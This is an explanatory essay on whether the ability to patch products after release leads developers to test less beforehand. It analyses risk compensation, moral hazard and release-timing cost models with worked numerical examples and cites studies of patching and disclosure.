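# Does the ability to fix products after release make developers less careful before it?

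## What do risk compensation and moral hazard mean for a product that can be fixed after release?

Manufacturers release most products with some defects still in them, and how long they choose to look for defects beforehand depends partly on what repairs will cost later. A carmaker that finds a faulty brake hose after sale has to recall the cars, which can take months and costs money for every car. If a payroll program miscalculates overtime, the company that sells it can often release a correction online the next day. Risk compensation, an idea from the study of accidents, and moral hazard, an idea from insurance, help explain how quick repair affects a maker's care before release.

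Suppose the payroll company has always tested each new version for three months. It learns that it can now send out a correction in a day, so it cuts testing to two months. It has become less careful in the sense that more errors will reach customers. Whether that is bad depends on how much harm the extra errors do before the correction takes effect, who suffers the harm, and whether the company estimated the harm correctly.

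### The terms

Pre-release testing is all the checking of a product before users outside the test group get it. The payroll company might have twenty bookkeepers run a month of invented wages through the new version. Residual defects are the defects still in the product at release, such as an overtime rule that goes wrong only for shifts that cross midnight. A post-release fix, or patch, is a change that repairs a defect in a product already in use. In this example, it is the corrected overtime rule that customers download.

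Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protection makes an activity safer or makes it feel safer. In a 2000 lecture surveying the idea for injury-prevention specialists, James Hedlund described it as the theory that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. For example, a climber might try a harder route because she has a rope. The Peltzman effect is risk compensation in response to a safety rule or device, named after the economist Sam Peltzman for his 1975 study of car safety regulation. People may also take less risk when a protection is removed. The economist David Henderson, writing for Econlib, recalls slowing from at least 65 miles an hour to 55 when his daughter took off her seat belt to reach a book.

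The offset is the share of a protection's expected benefit that riskier behaviour cancels. If a device would save 100 lives with driving unchanged, but saves 60 because drivers speed up, the offset is 40%. At 100% the device doesn't improve safety, and above 100% it does harm. Peltzman's study implied an offset of about 100% for driver deaths, though he later said in an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, that he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. Crandall and Graham found a much smaller offset in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984).

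With patches, the ability to repair is the protection and shorter testing is the riskier behaviour. Suppose easy patching would cut a company's yearly losses from residual defects from $1 million to $400,000 if it kept testing as before. If shorter testing raises the losses to $700,000, it offsets 50% of the reduction. Whether anyone is worse off also depends on the benefits of shorter testing. Henderson objected to judging car safety rules by deaths alone because drivers also benefit from the time they save by driving faster. Similarly, customers benefit from getting a useful program a month sooner.

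Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the resulting loss. *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an owner who declines to install an expensive fire-protection system because the building is insured. The owner need not intend to burn anything down. The paper also shows that people used the term loosely from the start, and an insurance writer complained in 1885 that it "involves rather a jumble of ideas than a definite perception". Economists later narrowed it to changes in behaviour that insurance causes and the insurer cannot detect. Several writers have insisted that, despite its name, the term carries no moral judgement.

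The undetected part matters for software. Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, use the phrase "hidden action" for a step by one party that the other cannot observe but that affects them both. Testing fits this description because a buyer sees the finished program but cannot see that the maker skipped a month of checks. In the payroll case, the omission also harms employees whose overtime goes missing, though they did not buy the program.

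Risk compensation and moral hazard can occur together, but either can occur alone. A climber who tries a harder route because she has a rope is compensating for the protection, but this isn't moral hazard, because a fall would hurt mainly her. Moral hazard occurs alone when an uninsured factory owner skimps on smoke filters because the neighbours breathe the smoke, since the owner has gained no protection to compensate for.

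### Three reasons for testing less

A company that shortens its testing once fixes become cheap may be doing so for any of three reasons. It may be substituting efficiently, replacing testing with later fixing where this lowers total cost, including the harm to everyone. It may be responding to moral hazard, because others bear much of the harm. Or it may be overestimating what a fix can do.

A little algebra keeps these apart. Let *T* be the cost of one more month of testing, including what is lost by waiting, and assume for simplicity that the company bears all of it. Let *F* be the cost of repairing later the defects that this month would have caught, and *H* the harm those defects do to everyone despite the repair. The company bears a share *s* of that harm, and before release it can only go by its own forecast of *H*, which we can call *E*. A company that looks to its own accounts skips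 the month when

*F* + *s* × *E* < *T*,

whereas skipping it lowers total cost only when

*F* + *H* < *T*.

The two conditions agree when the company bears all the harm (*s* = 1) and forecasts it correctly (*E* = *H*). With moral hazard, the company bears only part of the harm (*s* < 1), and with misjudged protection, it underestimates the harm (*E* < *H*).

Suppose an extra month of testing costs $100,000 and a fix after release costs $10,000 (the numbers are invented). If skipping the testing causes $50,000 of harm, the total cost is $60,000, so skipping it is the right decision whoever pays. If the harm is $300,000 but the company bears only $20,000 of it, the company spends $30,000 instead of $100,000, while the total cost to everyone is $310,000. If the company bears the whole $300,000 but expected only $50,000 because it thought every customer would install the fix within days, it loses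 $310,000 of its own money and would have done the extra testing had it known.

Fixing a program after release can be an efficient substitute for some of the care taken before it. In an early version of their model of patching, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) found that when two firms compete, the one offering customers greater value releases first, with more bugs. Its customers gain from having the program sooner and from better support afterwards. When the model has only one seller, that firm releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society.

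Firms also have a reason to release early that has little to do with the price of a fix. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) attributes the attitude of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" to the rewards for being first. Software becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it, and users who have built their work around one product find it hard to switch, so an early lead tends to last. A firm in such a market would hurry even if its fixes were fairly expensive. Early release is therefore weak evidence that cheap fixes cause firms to hurry.

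### What would tell them apart

If moral hazard is at work, makers should test more when they have to pay for more of the harm and nothing else changes. The best-known comparison of this kind involves cash machines. According to Anderson and Moore, American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could mostly insist that their system was secure. The British banks spent more on security but still suffered more fraud, which Anderson and Moore attribute to staff who knew that nobody would take complaints seriously. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two countries differ in many ways besides their liability rules. It does show that spending is a poor measure of care, and a software company's testing budget might mislead in the same way.

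Releasing software early with known bugs does not by itself prove moral hazard, because it can be profitable even for a firm that bears more of the damage. In the model in *Patching the Cloud*, a vendor that runs a program on its own servers bears more of the cost of defects than one whose program runs on customers' computers. The online vendor still does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller proportion of them.

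People can also become less careful because they overestimate how well a safeguard protects them. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who studies risk, looked for this effect after the United States required safety caps on aspirin and some other drugs in 1972. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), he reported no significant fall in aspirin poisonings and a rise in poisonings from related painkillers, which he attributed to parents growing less careful around supposedly "child proof" bottles. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, he listed misperception of the protection as one cause, alongside caps left off and carelessness that spread to products without caps. Carelessness could plausibly spread between software products too. A team used to correcting a website every day might do the same light testing on software inside a device that rarely goes online.

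The effect of the caps remains in dispute. The CPSC, the American consumer safety agency, estimated that child deaths from aspirin and oral prescription medicines were up to 45% lower than it would have projected without the packaging rules, or about 700 fewer deaths in total. Viscusi looked at poisonings and the agency at deaths, and both had to estimate what would have happened without the caps. The two findings therefore don't necessarily contradict each other, but they make it hard to treat the caps as a clear case of carelessness cancelling out a safeguard's benefit.

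In a later experiment that measured belief directly, Viscusi and Cavallo (1994) gave 200 people cigarette lighters with a child-resistant feature. The participants thought the new lighters were safer but showed no clear sign of overrating them, and the expected reduction in fire injuries far exceeded the expected harm from their reduced caution. The same check would work on a software maker. It would compare the firm's forecasts from before release (how fast it expected to find defects, how many users it expected to install a fix) with the figures from a year later. If the firm was regularly too optimistic, or if it tested more once it saw its own record, that would suggest it had misjudged.

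Efficient substitution is the hardest of the three to establish. An investigator would have to show that the savings from shorter testing, plus the value of having the product earlier, exceeded all the extra losses, including those of people who never dealt with the maker.

### Five steps in a fix

"Cheap to fix" usually refers to only part of a repair. A complete one has five steps.

Somebody has to notice a defect before it can be fixed, and Anderson's arithmetic suggests that this depends heavily on chance. Suppose a program has a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of use. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug a year. A defender who tests for ten thousand times as many hours will find many thousands, but will most likely still miss the one the attacker found. Different testers find different bugs, so the maker may well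 not be the first to know about a defect.

Next the maker has to devise the fix, which means finding the cause, changing the design and checking that the change breaks nothing else. Then it has to distribute the fix. Software made these two steps cheap. The maker doesn't have to tool up for a new part, and as *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) points out, repairing many copies costs almost no more than writing the patch once. A seller with ten million customers can spread that cost over all of them, so a larger market strengthens the case for releasing early and patching later. In the paper's model of physical goods, market size has no such effect on quality.

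Users often have to install fixes themselves, which takes time and interrupts their work. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a critical flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack hit more than 200,000 computers that had not installed it (August, Dao and Kim). *Upgraded software and embedded improvements* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2023) tracks the web servers of over 150,000 American firms and organisations from 2000 to 2018. Of those running software with severe flaws, 76% had not installed the free update six months after it came out.

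A patch may not undo harm that has already been done. Murciano-Goroff and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, where hackers got in through a flaw for which a patch had existed for two months and exposed the private information of more than 143 million people. Installing the patch afterwards fixes the flaw but doesn't make the exposed information private again.

A company could expect $50,000 of harm and get $300,000 if it misjudges how long these steps take. Suppose the overtime error costs $2,000 a day until the fix is installed. The company expects to notice the error in 14 days, write and send out the correction in one, and have it on customers' machines 10 days later. That is 25 days, or $50,000. In fact, it takes 60 days for anyone to notice the error and an average of 89 for customers to install the correction. Even though the company writes and sends out the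 correction in one day, as expected, the error lasts 150 days on average and costs $300,000.

The slow steps vary a good deal between products. For AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, much depends on who holds the copies. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, where the provider can change or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, copy and alter the trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

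| Step | Car part | Downloaded program | Online service | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Warranty claims and accident reports, often slow | Crash reports, complaints, outside researchers | The provider's own records, often quick | Usage records if hosted, though a wrong answer can look like a right one |
| Devising | New design, tooling and parts | A change to the code, then retesting | A change to the code, then retesting | Further training or an added filter, with side effects that are hard to predict |
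| Distributing | Parts and labour for every car | Almost free per copy | A change on the provider's servers | Hosted: as for an online service. Open-weight: a new version to download |
| Installing | The owner brings the car in | The user or an IT department, unless updates are automatic | Nothing for the user to do | Hosted: nothing for the user to do. Open-weight: each holder of a copy decides |
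| Undoing harm | Compensation, but no cure for a serious injury | Sometimes possible from backups; not for leaked data | Sometimes possible from backups; not for leaked data | Depends on what users did with the output |

Moving a program onto the provider's servers removes most of the delay in installing fixes, which is a large gain, judging by the figures from Murciano-Goroff and colleagues. It helps much less with the problem in the bottom row of the table, where a company that can change its product within an hour may be no better placed than a carmaker.

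## When do cheaper fixes justify less testing before release?

Testing usually finds many defects in the first weeks and fewer later. Eventually another week of testing costs more than it saves, and cheaper fixes make that happen sooner. A simple model of release timing gives a rough idea of how much sooner. In the model, cheaper fixes can lead a company to release a product with so many more defects that their total cost is as high as before, and this can still be the best choice for everyone.

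### The release-timing model

Suppose the payroll company has a finished version of its program that contains *B* defects. Each week its testers find a constant share of the defects still there. Call this share λ. After *T* weeks of testing (*T* now stands for time, not for a cost), the number left is

B × e^(−λT).

If a product starts with 100 defects and λ is 0.1, testers find about 10 in the first week. About 50 remain after 7 weeks, 25 after 14 and 10 after 23. The number remaining halves about every 7 weeks, so getting from 10 defects to 5 takes as long as getting from 100 to 50.

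Goel and Okumoto (1979) built a model of software reliability on this assumption. In their model, failures occur at random and the curve describes the average. Okumoto and Goel (1980) then added costs and looked for the cheapest time to release. Later researchers have kept the assumption but changed other parts of the model. In *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, August and Niculescu (2013) use it to study firms whose customers find many of the defects.

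Each week before release costs the company *c*, which covers the testers' wages and whatever the company and its customers lose by waiting. Each residual defect costs *k*, which covers the repair and the harm. The total is

cT + kB × e^(−λT).

The first part grows with every week of testing, and the second shrinks. Another week finds λ times the number of defects still left and saves *k* on each of them. It is worth doing as long as this saving exceeds *c*, so the company should stop when

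λkB × e^(−λT) = c.

Solving for the number of weeks gives the best testing time:

T* = (1/λ) × ln(λkB/c),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If λ*kB* is smaller than *c*, even the first week costs more than it saves, and the best testing time is zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *B* is 100, λ is 0.1, *c* is $50,000, and the cost of a residual defect falls from $50,000 to $10,000.

| | Expensive fixes | Cheap fixes, testing unchanged | Cheap fixes, best testing time |
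|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each residual defect | $50,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Weeks of testing | 23.0 | 23.0 | 6.9 |
| Residual defects | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Cost of testing and delay | $1.15m | $1.15m | $0.35m |
| Cost after release | $0.50m | $0.10m | $0.50m |
| Total | $1.65m | $1.25m | $0.85m |

After 23 weeks, another week of testing would cost $50,000 and find about one defect. That is worth it only if the defect would cost more than $50,000 after release. If each defect left in the product costs $10,000, the company should stop testing when another week would find only five defects, which happens when 50 remain.

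If the company had kept testing for 23 weeks, cheap fixes would have cut the cost after release from $500,000 to $100,000. By testing for only 6.9 weeks, the company brings that cost back to $500,000. The offset is 100%, as large as the one Peltzman's study implied for drivers. But the total cost, including testing, has fallen by $800,000, about half from cheaper fixes and half from the sixteen weeks saved. As long as *k* includes the harm to everyone, this is efficient substitution, and an investigator who looked only at losses after release would wrongly conclude that cheap fixes had achieved nothing.

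The cost of the remaining defects returns to exactly $500,000 because the number left at the best stopping point is *c*/(λ*k*), and multiplying by *k* gives *c*/λ, whatever *k* is. This stops being true only when fixes get so cheap that the company should not test at all, which in the example happens once *k* falls below $5,000. At $2,000, the company releases the product with all 100 defects, and they cost $200,000.

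The rule also depends on the shape of the curve. Some defects are easier to find than others, so testers may find the easy ones first and then slow down more than the model assumes. Suppose the number left after *T* weeks is 100/(1 + *T*/10), which starts at the same pace of ten a week but flattens sooner. The same fall in *k* then shortens the best testing time from 21.6 weeks to 4.1, and the cost after release drops from $1.58 million to $0.71 million. With testing unchanged, it would have dropped to $0.32 million, so the shorter testing offsets 31% of the saving. The company behaves just as sensibly under either curve, so the size of the offset is little help in judging whether a developer has become careless.

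The length of testing doesn't either. The number of defects the company should leave, *c*/(λ*k*), doesn't depend on how many the program started with. If it started with 200 defects instead of 100, it would need seven more weeks of testing and would still be released with ten. A company that writes better code can stop testing much sooner. August and Niculescu cite industry averages for organisations at five levels of "process maturity", a rating of how well they define, measure and control their work. The averages run from 7.5 defects per thousand lines of code at the lowest level to 1.05 at the highest. At that ratio, if the worse company started with 100 defects, the better one would start with 14. With *k* at $50,000, the better company would need 3.4 weeks of testing instead of 23 to get down to ten.

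### What a residual defect costs

The model treats *k* as given, but a company has to estimate it. Many programmers and researchers believe that defects take more effort to resolve the longer they stay in a program, and companies have spent heavily on new ways of working to catch them sooner. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, tested this belief on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no evidence for it.

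This makes the repair a weaker reason for testing. If a repair takes as long after release as before it, the company pays for it either way, and only the extra costs of finding the defect late belong in *k*. These include dealing with complaints, distributing the fix and, above all, whatever the defect does to users in the meantime. Menzies and colleagues measured the effort of resolving issues, not the effect on users.

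Suppose handling a defect after release costs $2,000, and an average defect does $2,000 of harm a week. If users take 20 weeks to notice it and the company takes another four to get a fix onto their machines, *k* is $50,000. If each step takes two weeks, *k* is $10,000. Faster noticing and fixing therefore account for the entire drop in the earlier example. A company that could write fixes for nothing but still took 20 weeks to hear about defects would have little reason to cut its testing.

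### Large markets and single sellers

The number of customers also matters because a seller can spread the cost of writing a patch over all of them, as Arora and colleagues pointed out. Suppose each week of delay costs every customer $5, each remaining defect does $1 of harm per customer before the fix arrives, and each fix costs $20,000 to make. With 10,000 customers, *c* is $50,000 and *k* is $30,000, and the formula gives 17.9 weeks of testing with 17 defects left. With 100,000 customers, *c* rises tenfold to $500,000 but *k* rises only fourfold to $120,000, so the best testing time falls to 8.8 weeks and 42 defects remain.

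A maker of physical goods gets no such advantage. If replacing a faulty part costs $2 per copy, the total is again $20,000 for 10,000 customers, but it grows to $200,000 for 100,000. Because all the costs rise together, the best testing time stays at 17.9 weeks. In Arora and colleagues' model, when costs are comparable, a software monopolist releases its product with more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods, but also invests more in support afterwards.

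The example leaves out the testers' wages, which don't grow with the number of customers either. If wages made up most of *c* and a fix cost very little to make, a larger market would justify more testing, because the same testing would protect more people. The case for early release in a large market therefore depends on how much customers lose from a week's delay as well as on how much a fix costs to make.

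Early release and investment in fixing also reinforce each other. In the 2003 version of the model, Arora and colleagues show that a firm that invests more in patching can enter the market earlier. Earlier release, in turn, makes that investment more valuable because more defects remain. In the base example, an improvement that takes $1,000 off the cost of each residual defect saves $10,000 per release if 10 defects remain and $50,000 if 50 do. So a company with short tests and a large repair team may have chosen a sensible combination.

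Market size also explains why the single seller in the model releases later, and with fewer defects, than would be best for society. A monopolist can usually earn more by selling fewer copies at a higher price. It then has fewer customers to share the cost of a patch, so patching is less attractive than it should be. Suppose all 100,000 people should ideally have the program, but the company sets a price that only 50,000 will pay. Its *c* is then $250,000 and its *k* $70,000, so it tests for 10.3 weeks and releases with 36 defects. If it served everyone, it would do better to test for 8.8 weeks and release with 42.

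This reasoning depends on several assumptions. The seller must lose money when defects hurt its customers, as it will if they know roughly how buggy the program is and pay less for it. It must also lose money when customers have to wait for the release. Defects must harm only the customers, and a fix must cost about the same however many copies are in use. The first assumption is doubtful in many markets, because buyers can't see how much testing a program has had. A monopolist whose customers overestimate its program's quality may well release too early.

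Similarly, in *Patching the Cloud*, a vendor that runs its program on its own servers may leave fewer defects after patching than is efficient. These results are theoretical and don't establish that real software companies test too much.

### When users find the defects

August and Niculescu go further into what happens to a defect after release. While the firm is still testing, the rate at which it finds a given defect depends on its own effort. After release, the rate depends on its users:

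share of users who send reports × number of users × rate at which each of them finds a given defect.

In the model, the firm stops its own testing on release day, an assumption made for simplicity. The number of users starts at zero, then grows faster as the program catches on and more slowly if it has many defects. Hardly anyone is therefore looking for defects just after release, though users may later find them much faster than the firm's testers would have. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the firm finds defects at a rate of 3 per undiscovered defect. If everyone in the market adopted the program and a quarter of them sent reports, the users' rate would be about 12.

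By 2010, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was getting 2.5 million crash reports a day. Microsoft's chief executive told customers in 2002 that automatic reports had let the company address 29% of the errors involving Windows XP and the applications running on it in a single update. Users also run programs on machines and alongside other software that the maker's testers don't have. Testers often can't reproduce a reported error because its cause lies in something else on the customer's computer. Another month of testing before release may find very few defects of this kind.

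Better reporting shortens the time a defect goes unnoticed, which lowers *k*. August and Niculescu show that it often leads to earlier release, particularly when defects do a lot of damage to the firm's goodwill and reports are cheap to process. But processing a report costs money, because someone has to read it, work out what went wrong and check whether the firm already knows about it. A study they cite found that recognising a duplicate can take more than 20 minutes. A defect that a customer reports therefore costs more to process than one that a tester finds.

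If processing reports is expensive and users find defects slowly compared with the firm's own testers, better reporting can be a reason to release later. The defect in the earlier example did $2,000 of harm a week and cost $50,000 in all. Suppose more users agree to send reports, so that the company notices the defect after 18 weeks instead of 20 but spends an extra $6,000 on reading them. The harm falls by only $4,000, so *k* rises to $52,000. The best testing time then rises from 23.0 weeks to 23.4, because the company does a little better by finding more of the defects itself.

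The effect is similarly small in August and Niculescu's example. The product's life is 1.5 units of time, and the best release date stays between 0.94 and 0.99 as the share of users who send reports goes from none to all. Doubling the market size reverses the effect, because users then find defects so much faster that the benefit outweighs the cost of processing their reports. The result also depends on the assumption that the firm processes every report, which August and Niculescu justify by citing consumer protection law and possible liability. A firm that could read a sample of the reports and discard the rest would have less reason to delay release.

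In the model, if a firm has too few people to fix reported defects quickly, it has a reason to delay release even when users report defects well. More reports would only add to its backlog of known defects. Users would also keep reporting the same unfixed defects, and each duplicate would take up more of the firm's time.

A company can also get some of the benefit of users' reports before release through a beta test, in which selected customers try the program first. August and Niculescu find that a larger beta group justifies a longer test if the firm has few defects left and can process reports cheaply. The larger group finds defects faster, so each extra week of testing finds more of them. If reports are expensive to process, a larger group tends to lead to an earlier release.

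The basic formula has a similar pattern. If testers become 20% faster, λ rises from 0.1 to 0.12. The best testing time then falls from 23.0 weeks to 20.7 when each remaining defect costs $50,000, but rises from 6.9 weeks to 7.3 when each costs $10,000. It rises in the second case because the company was stopping early and each extra week of testing is now better value.

August and Niculescu offer Apple's iOS 5 as a case that fits their model. Apple released this version of its phone software fairly soon after the previous one, and it had flaws that drained the battery. Apple had well-organised development and many users likely to report problems, both of which favour early release in the model. But August and Niculescu chose the example afterwards, and a company that hurried for another reason, such as a rival's launch date, would have looked the same from outside.

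### When the cost really falls

Cheaper fixes justify less testing only if *k* has fallen overall, including the part that comes from defects nobody notices. August and Niculescu point out that a security breach can happen without interrupting the program, and that attackers can use the same flaw repeatedly before anyone detects it. A few defects like this can cancel the gain from quick repair. Suppose four in five residual defects cost $10,000 each, because the company notices and fixes them within four weeks. The fifth goes unnoticed and does $2,000 of harm a week for two years, so it costs $210,000 including handling. The average is then $50,000, and the best testing time is back at 23 weeks, provided testing finds the unnoticed kind of defect as readily as the others. A company that estimated *k* only from the defects it had heard about would test for just 6.9 weeks.

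If a company tested for 6.9 weeks when *k* was really $50,000, its total cost would be $2.85 million, which is $1.2 million more than necessary. The opposite mistake, testing for 23 weeks when *k* was really $10,000, would waste only $0.4 million. Uncertainty about *k* is therefore a reason to test somewhat longer. If the company thought the two values equally likely, it should test for about 18 weeks rather than 15, the midpoint of the two answers.

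The fix also has to arrive promptly. Arora, Telang and Hao (2008) modelled a vendor that has a protected period to patch a security flaw before the flaw becomes public. They found that the vendor typically takes longer than would be best for society. A company that can fix a flaw quickly may therefore not have enough reason to do so. The delay counted in *k* also includes the time users take to install the patch.

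The model also adds up harm in dollars. This works reasonably well for an overtime payment that arrives a month late, but badly for harm that no later payment or patch can undo. Unless *k* includes the harm to everyone, the formula gives the best testing time for the company alone.

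## When does someone else pay for an early release?

A company choosing a release date usually weighs the costs it will pay itself. Suppose each defect left in the payroll program still costs a total of $50,000, but the company pays only $10,000 of that, for handling complaints and writing the fix. Its 1,000 customers and their employees bear the other $40,000. That is $40 per customer, perhaps $20 for half an hour spent installing the fix and $20 in miscalculated overtime.

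The company still pays the full $50,000 for each week of testing and delay. With $10,000 in place of *k*, the formula gives a stopping time of 6.9 weeks, when 50 defects remain. The best time for everyone together is still 23.0 weeks, when 10 remain. Stopping early raises the total cost from $1.65 million to $2.85 million. The company gains $0.4 million, while its customers and their employees lose an extra $1.6 million.

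A company that bore the whole cost of an early release could still release just as early if it underestimated that cost. But it would lose its own money and might learn from that. With moral hazard, the company profits from the decision, so it has no reason to change with experience.

How much this matters depends heavily on the company's share of the cost of each defect:

| Company's share | Weeks of testing | Residual defects | Cost to the company | Cost to others | Total |
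|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.0 | 10 | $1.65m | none | $1.65m |
| 50% | 16.1 | 20 | $1.30m | $0.50m | $1.80m |
| 20% | 6.9 | 50 | $0.85m | $2.00m | $2.85m |
| 10% | 0 | 100 | $0.50m | $4.50m | $5.00m |

A company that bears half the cost tests for seven fewer weeks, but this adds only about $0.15 million to the total cost because the skipped weeks are the least productive. If it bears 10%, it doesn't test at all and the total cost triples.

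The example also assumes that the company bears the whole cost of delay. But customers lose something by waiting too, and a company that neglects its customers may also neglect that loss. If it bore 20% of the cost of delay as well as 20% of the cost of defects, the two distortions would cancel and it would test for 23.0 weeks. If it bore half the cost of delay, it would test for 13.9 weeks. Third parties rarely gain from an earlier release, so the incentive to release early should be strongest where defects hurt them.

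### How patching can shift the cost

Patching can create this problem where little of it existed before. Suppose the payroll company used to send technicians to each customer's office to correct errors, and so paid $40,000 of the $50,000 cost of a defect. It tested for 20.8 weeks, and the total cost was $1.66 million, close to the lowest possible. Now customers download and install the fixes themselves. The cost of a defect falls to $30,000, of which the company pays $10,000.

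Each defect does 40% less damage, but the total cost rises to $1.85 million because the company cuts its testing to 6.9 weeks. If it had counted everybody's costs, it would have tested for 17.9 weeks and the total would have fallen to $1.40 million. The new repair method is better, and the loss comes from how it divides the cost.

Installing a fix can take a lot of work. A large organisation may test a patch on a copy of its systems, install it on the real ones and then test again. *Security Patch Management*, a theoretical paper, treats patching as a game between a vendor, which chooses when to release fixes, and a customer firm, which chooses when to install them. Its subtitle, "Share the Burden or Share the Damage?", refers to the work of patching and the losses from attacks, either of which the vendor might share. A vendor that shared neither would have little reason to care whether its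 customers had to install patches every week or every three months.

### Licences and buyers who cannot judge quality

Software licences commonly disclaim any promise that the program works correctly and cap what the seller owes, often at the price paid. A customer who pays $500 a year for the payroll program and loses $5,000 through its errors could recover at most $500 under such a cap. The customer's employees never agreed to the licence, but they will normally raise a missing payment with their employer, and few will know which program made the mistake.

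These terms would do less harm if buyers could judge quality. Each customer can expect to lose $2,000 if the program has 50 defects left and $400 if it has 10. Customers who knew this, and who counted their employees' losses as their own, would pay $1,600 less for the buggier version. Selling that version to 1,000 customers would save the company $0.4 million but reduce its revenue by $1.6 million, so it would test for 23 weeks even if the licence excluded all liability.

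Buyers generally can't tell how carefully a program was made, though. Two payroll programs might look the same in a demonstration, even if one causes each customer $200 of errors a year and the other $1,000. Suppose the careful program costs $300 more per customer to make. An informed buyer would pay the extra $300. A buyer who can't tell the programs apart pays the same for both, so the careful seller earns $300 less on every sale and has a reason to stop being careful. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. Anderson and Moore apply it to software and argue that developers get no reward for making their code more secure when most users can't recognise secure code.

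Better information helps only buyers. The WannaCry attack of 2017 also hit Britain's National Health Service, which, as Murciano-Goroff and colleagues note, had to cancel thousands of operations, including those of emergency patients. The patients hadn't chosen the software and had no say in when the health service installed the update. The case also shows that customers, like vendors, can put other people at risk by taking less care, as when they put off installing a patch.

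### Vendors that run their own software

In *Patching the Cloud*, an online vendor bears more of the cost of defects than a vendor whose customers run the program themselves, but it does best by releasing earlier and fixing a smaller proportion of the defects. It also makes a larger profit. This seems to contradict the idea that vendors are less careful because they escape the cost of defects, and would be more careful if they bore more of it.

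This could happen in the simple model, where a company chooses its testing time based on its own cost per defect, which is its share multiplied by *k*. Moving the program online raises the company's share, but it can also reduce *k*, because noticing errors and installing fixes take less time. Suppose the share rises from 20% to 80% while *k* falls from $50,000 to $10,000. The company's own cost per defect then drops from $10,000 to $8,000. It tests for 4.7 weeks instead of 6.9 and leaves about 62 defects instead of 50, but the total cost falls from $2.85 million to $0.86 million. The lowest possible total at the new *k* is $0.85 million, so hardly any moral hazard remains.

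Another reason may be that when customers know roughly how buggy a program is, the vendor already pays for their losses through a lower price, so paying for them directly makes it only slightly more careful.

Fixing fewer defects can also make sense for an online vendor. Suppose an error crashes the monthly overtime report. If the program runs on customers' machines, a thousand bookkeepers each lose an hour, but if it runs on the vendor's servers, one engineer can restart the report before most customers notice. The vendor might reasonably leave the error unfixed for years and restart the report each time it crashes.

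So the claim that bearing the cost makes a vendor careful assumes that nothing else changes. In the simple model, with *k* and the cost of delay held constant, a vendor that bears a larger share of the cost always tests more, up to the point where it bears all of it. A move online changes several things at once, so a rise in defects afterwards doesn't prove that the vendor has become careless.

### Making flaws public

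Publishing a flaw is another way to put pressure on a vendor. While a flaw stays secret, customers can't complain about it and the vendor can leave it for later. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, measured the effect of disclosure using records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT, an American centre that receives reports of flaws and passes them on to vendors. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. For example, a 1% chance of release each day would rise to about 2.5%. If those chances stayed constant, the average wait would fall from 100 days to 40.

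This large effect is what we would expect from moral hazard, since the vendors evidently could have moved faster. But some of it may arise because people don't publish flaws at random. They may publish when the vendor has nearly finished a patch, or when attackers are already using the flaw, and in either case the patch might have come quickly anyway.

Pressure from legislation seems to work in the same direction. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, combined a US government database of flaws with CERT records and vendors' websites, and found that vendors patched faster when they faced such pressure. Vendors were also quicker to patch flaws that seriously threatened the secrecy or accuracy of data than flaws that mainly threatened to cause an outage. Customers notice outages soonest, so a vendor that cared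 only about complaints would presumably fix those flaws first. The finding is slight evidence that vendors care about more than complaints, though a data leak also brings worse publicity than an outage.

Disclosure can also help attackers, who read the announcements too. Murciano-Goroff and colleagues point out that forcing disclosure could make security worse if users are slow to install the patches. They suggest that vendors might do better to release updates with less information about the flaws they fix. This weakens disclosure as a remedy, because users can hardly hold a vendor accountable for flaws they never hear about.

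Both studies measure how fast vendors fix flaws, not how carefully they test. Disclosure could lead vendors to test more if it made each remaining defect cost them more. If bad publicity raised the payroll company's own cost per defect from $10,000 to $15,000, it would test for 11.0 weeks instead of 6.9. But a vendor could also hire a faster repair team and leave its testing unchanged.

### Fixing the symptom

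Outsiders can see when a patch comes out but can't easily judge how good it is. *Incentivizing Deep Fixes in Software Economies* (Rao, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a deep fix, which corrects the underlying cause of a bug, from a shallow fix, which only suppresses the symptom. After a shallow fix, other bugs with the same cause may soon appear.

A programmer could fix the overtime rule that goes wrong for shifts that cross midnight by adding a special case for night shifts, which would take a day and cost $5,000. The real cause might be the way the program stores dates, and correcting that costs $60,000. If the company leaves the date storage alone, four more errors will turn up, for example at the end of a month or when the clocks change. Each will cost the company $10,000 and its customers $40,000. The company therefore expects to pay $45,000 if it adds the special case and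 $60,000 if it corrects the date storage, so it adds the special case. Including the customers' costs, the special case comes to $205,000, compared with $60,000 for correcting the date storage.

Rao and colleagues study a market in which users offer money for a fix and freelance programmers compete to supply it. In their model, a cause can be thought of as a set of places in the code, and a bug as some combination of those places going wrong. A cause with four places can produce 15 different bugs. A fix works if it covers at least the places involved in the reported bug. If that bug involves two places, a shallow fix covers only those two and prevents three bugs, the reported one and the two that involve just one of those places. The deepest fix covers all four places and prevents all 15 bugs. If the cost of a fix is proportional to the number of places it covers, the deepest fix costs twice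 as much as the shallow one and prevents five times as many bugs.

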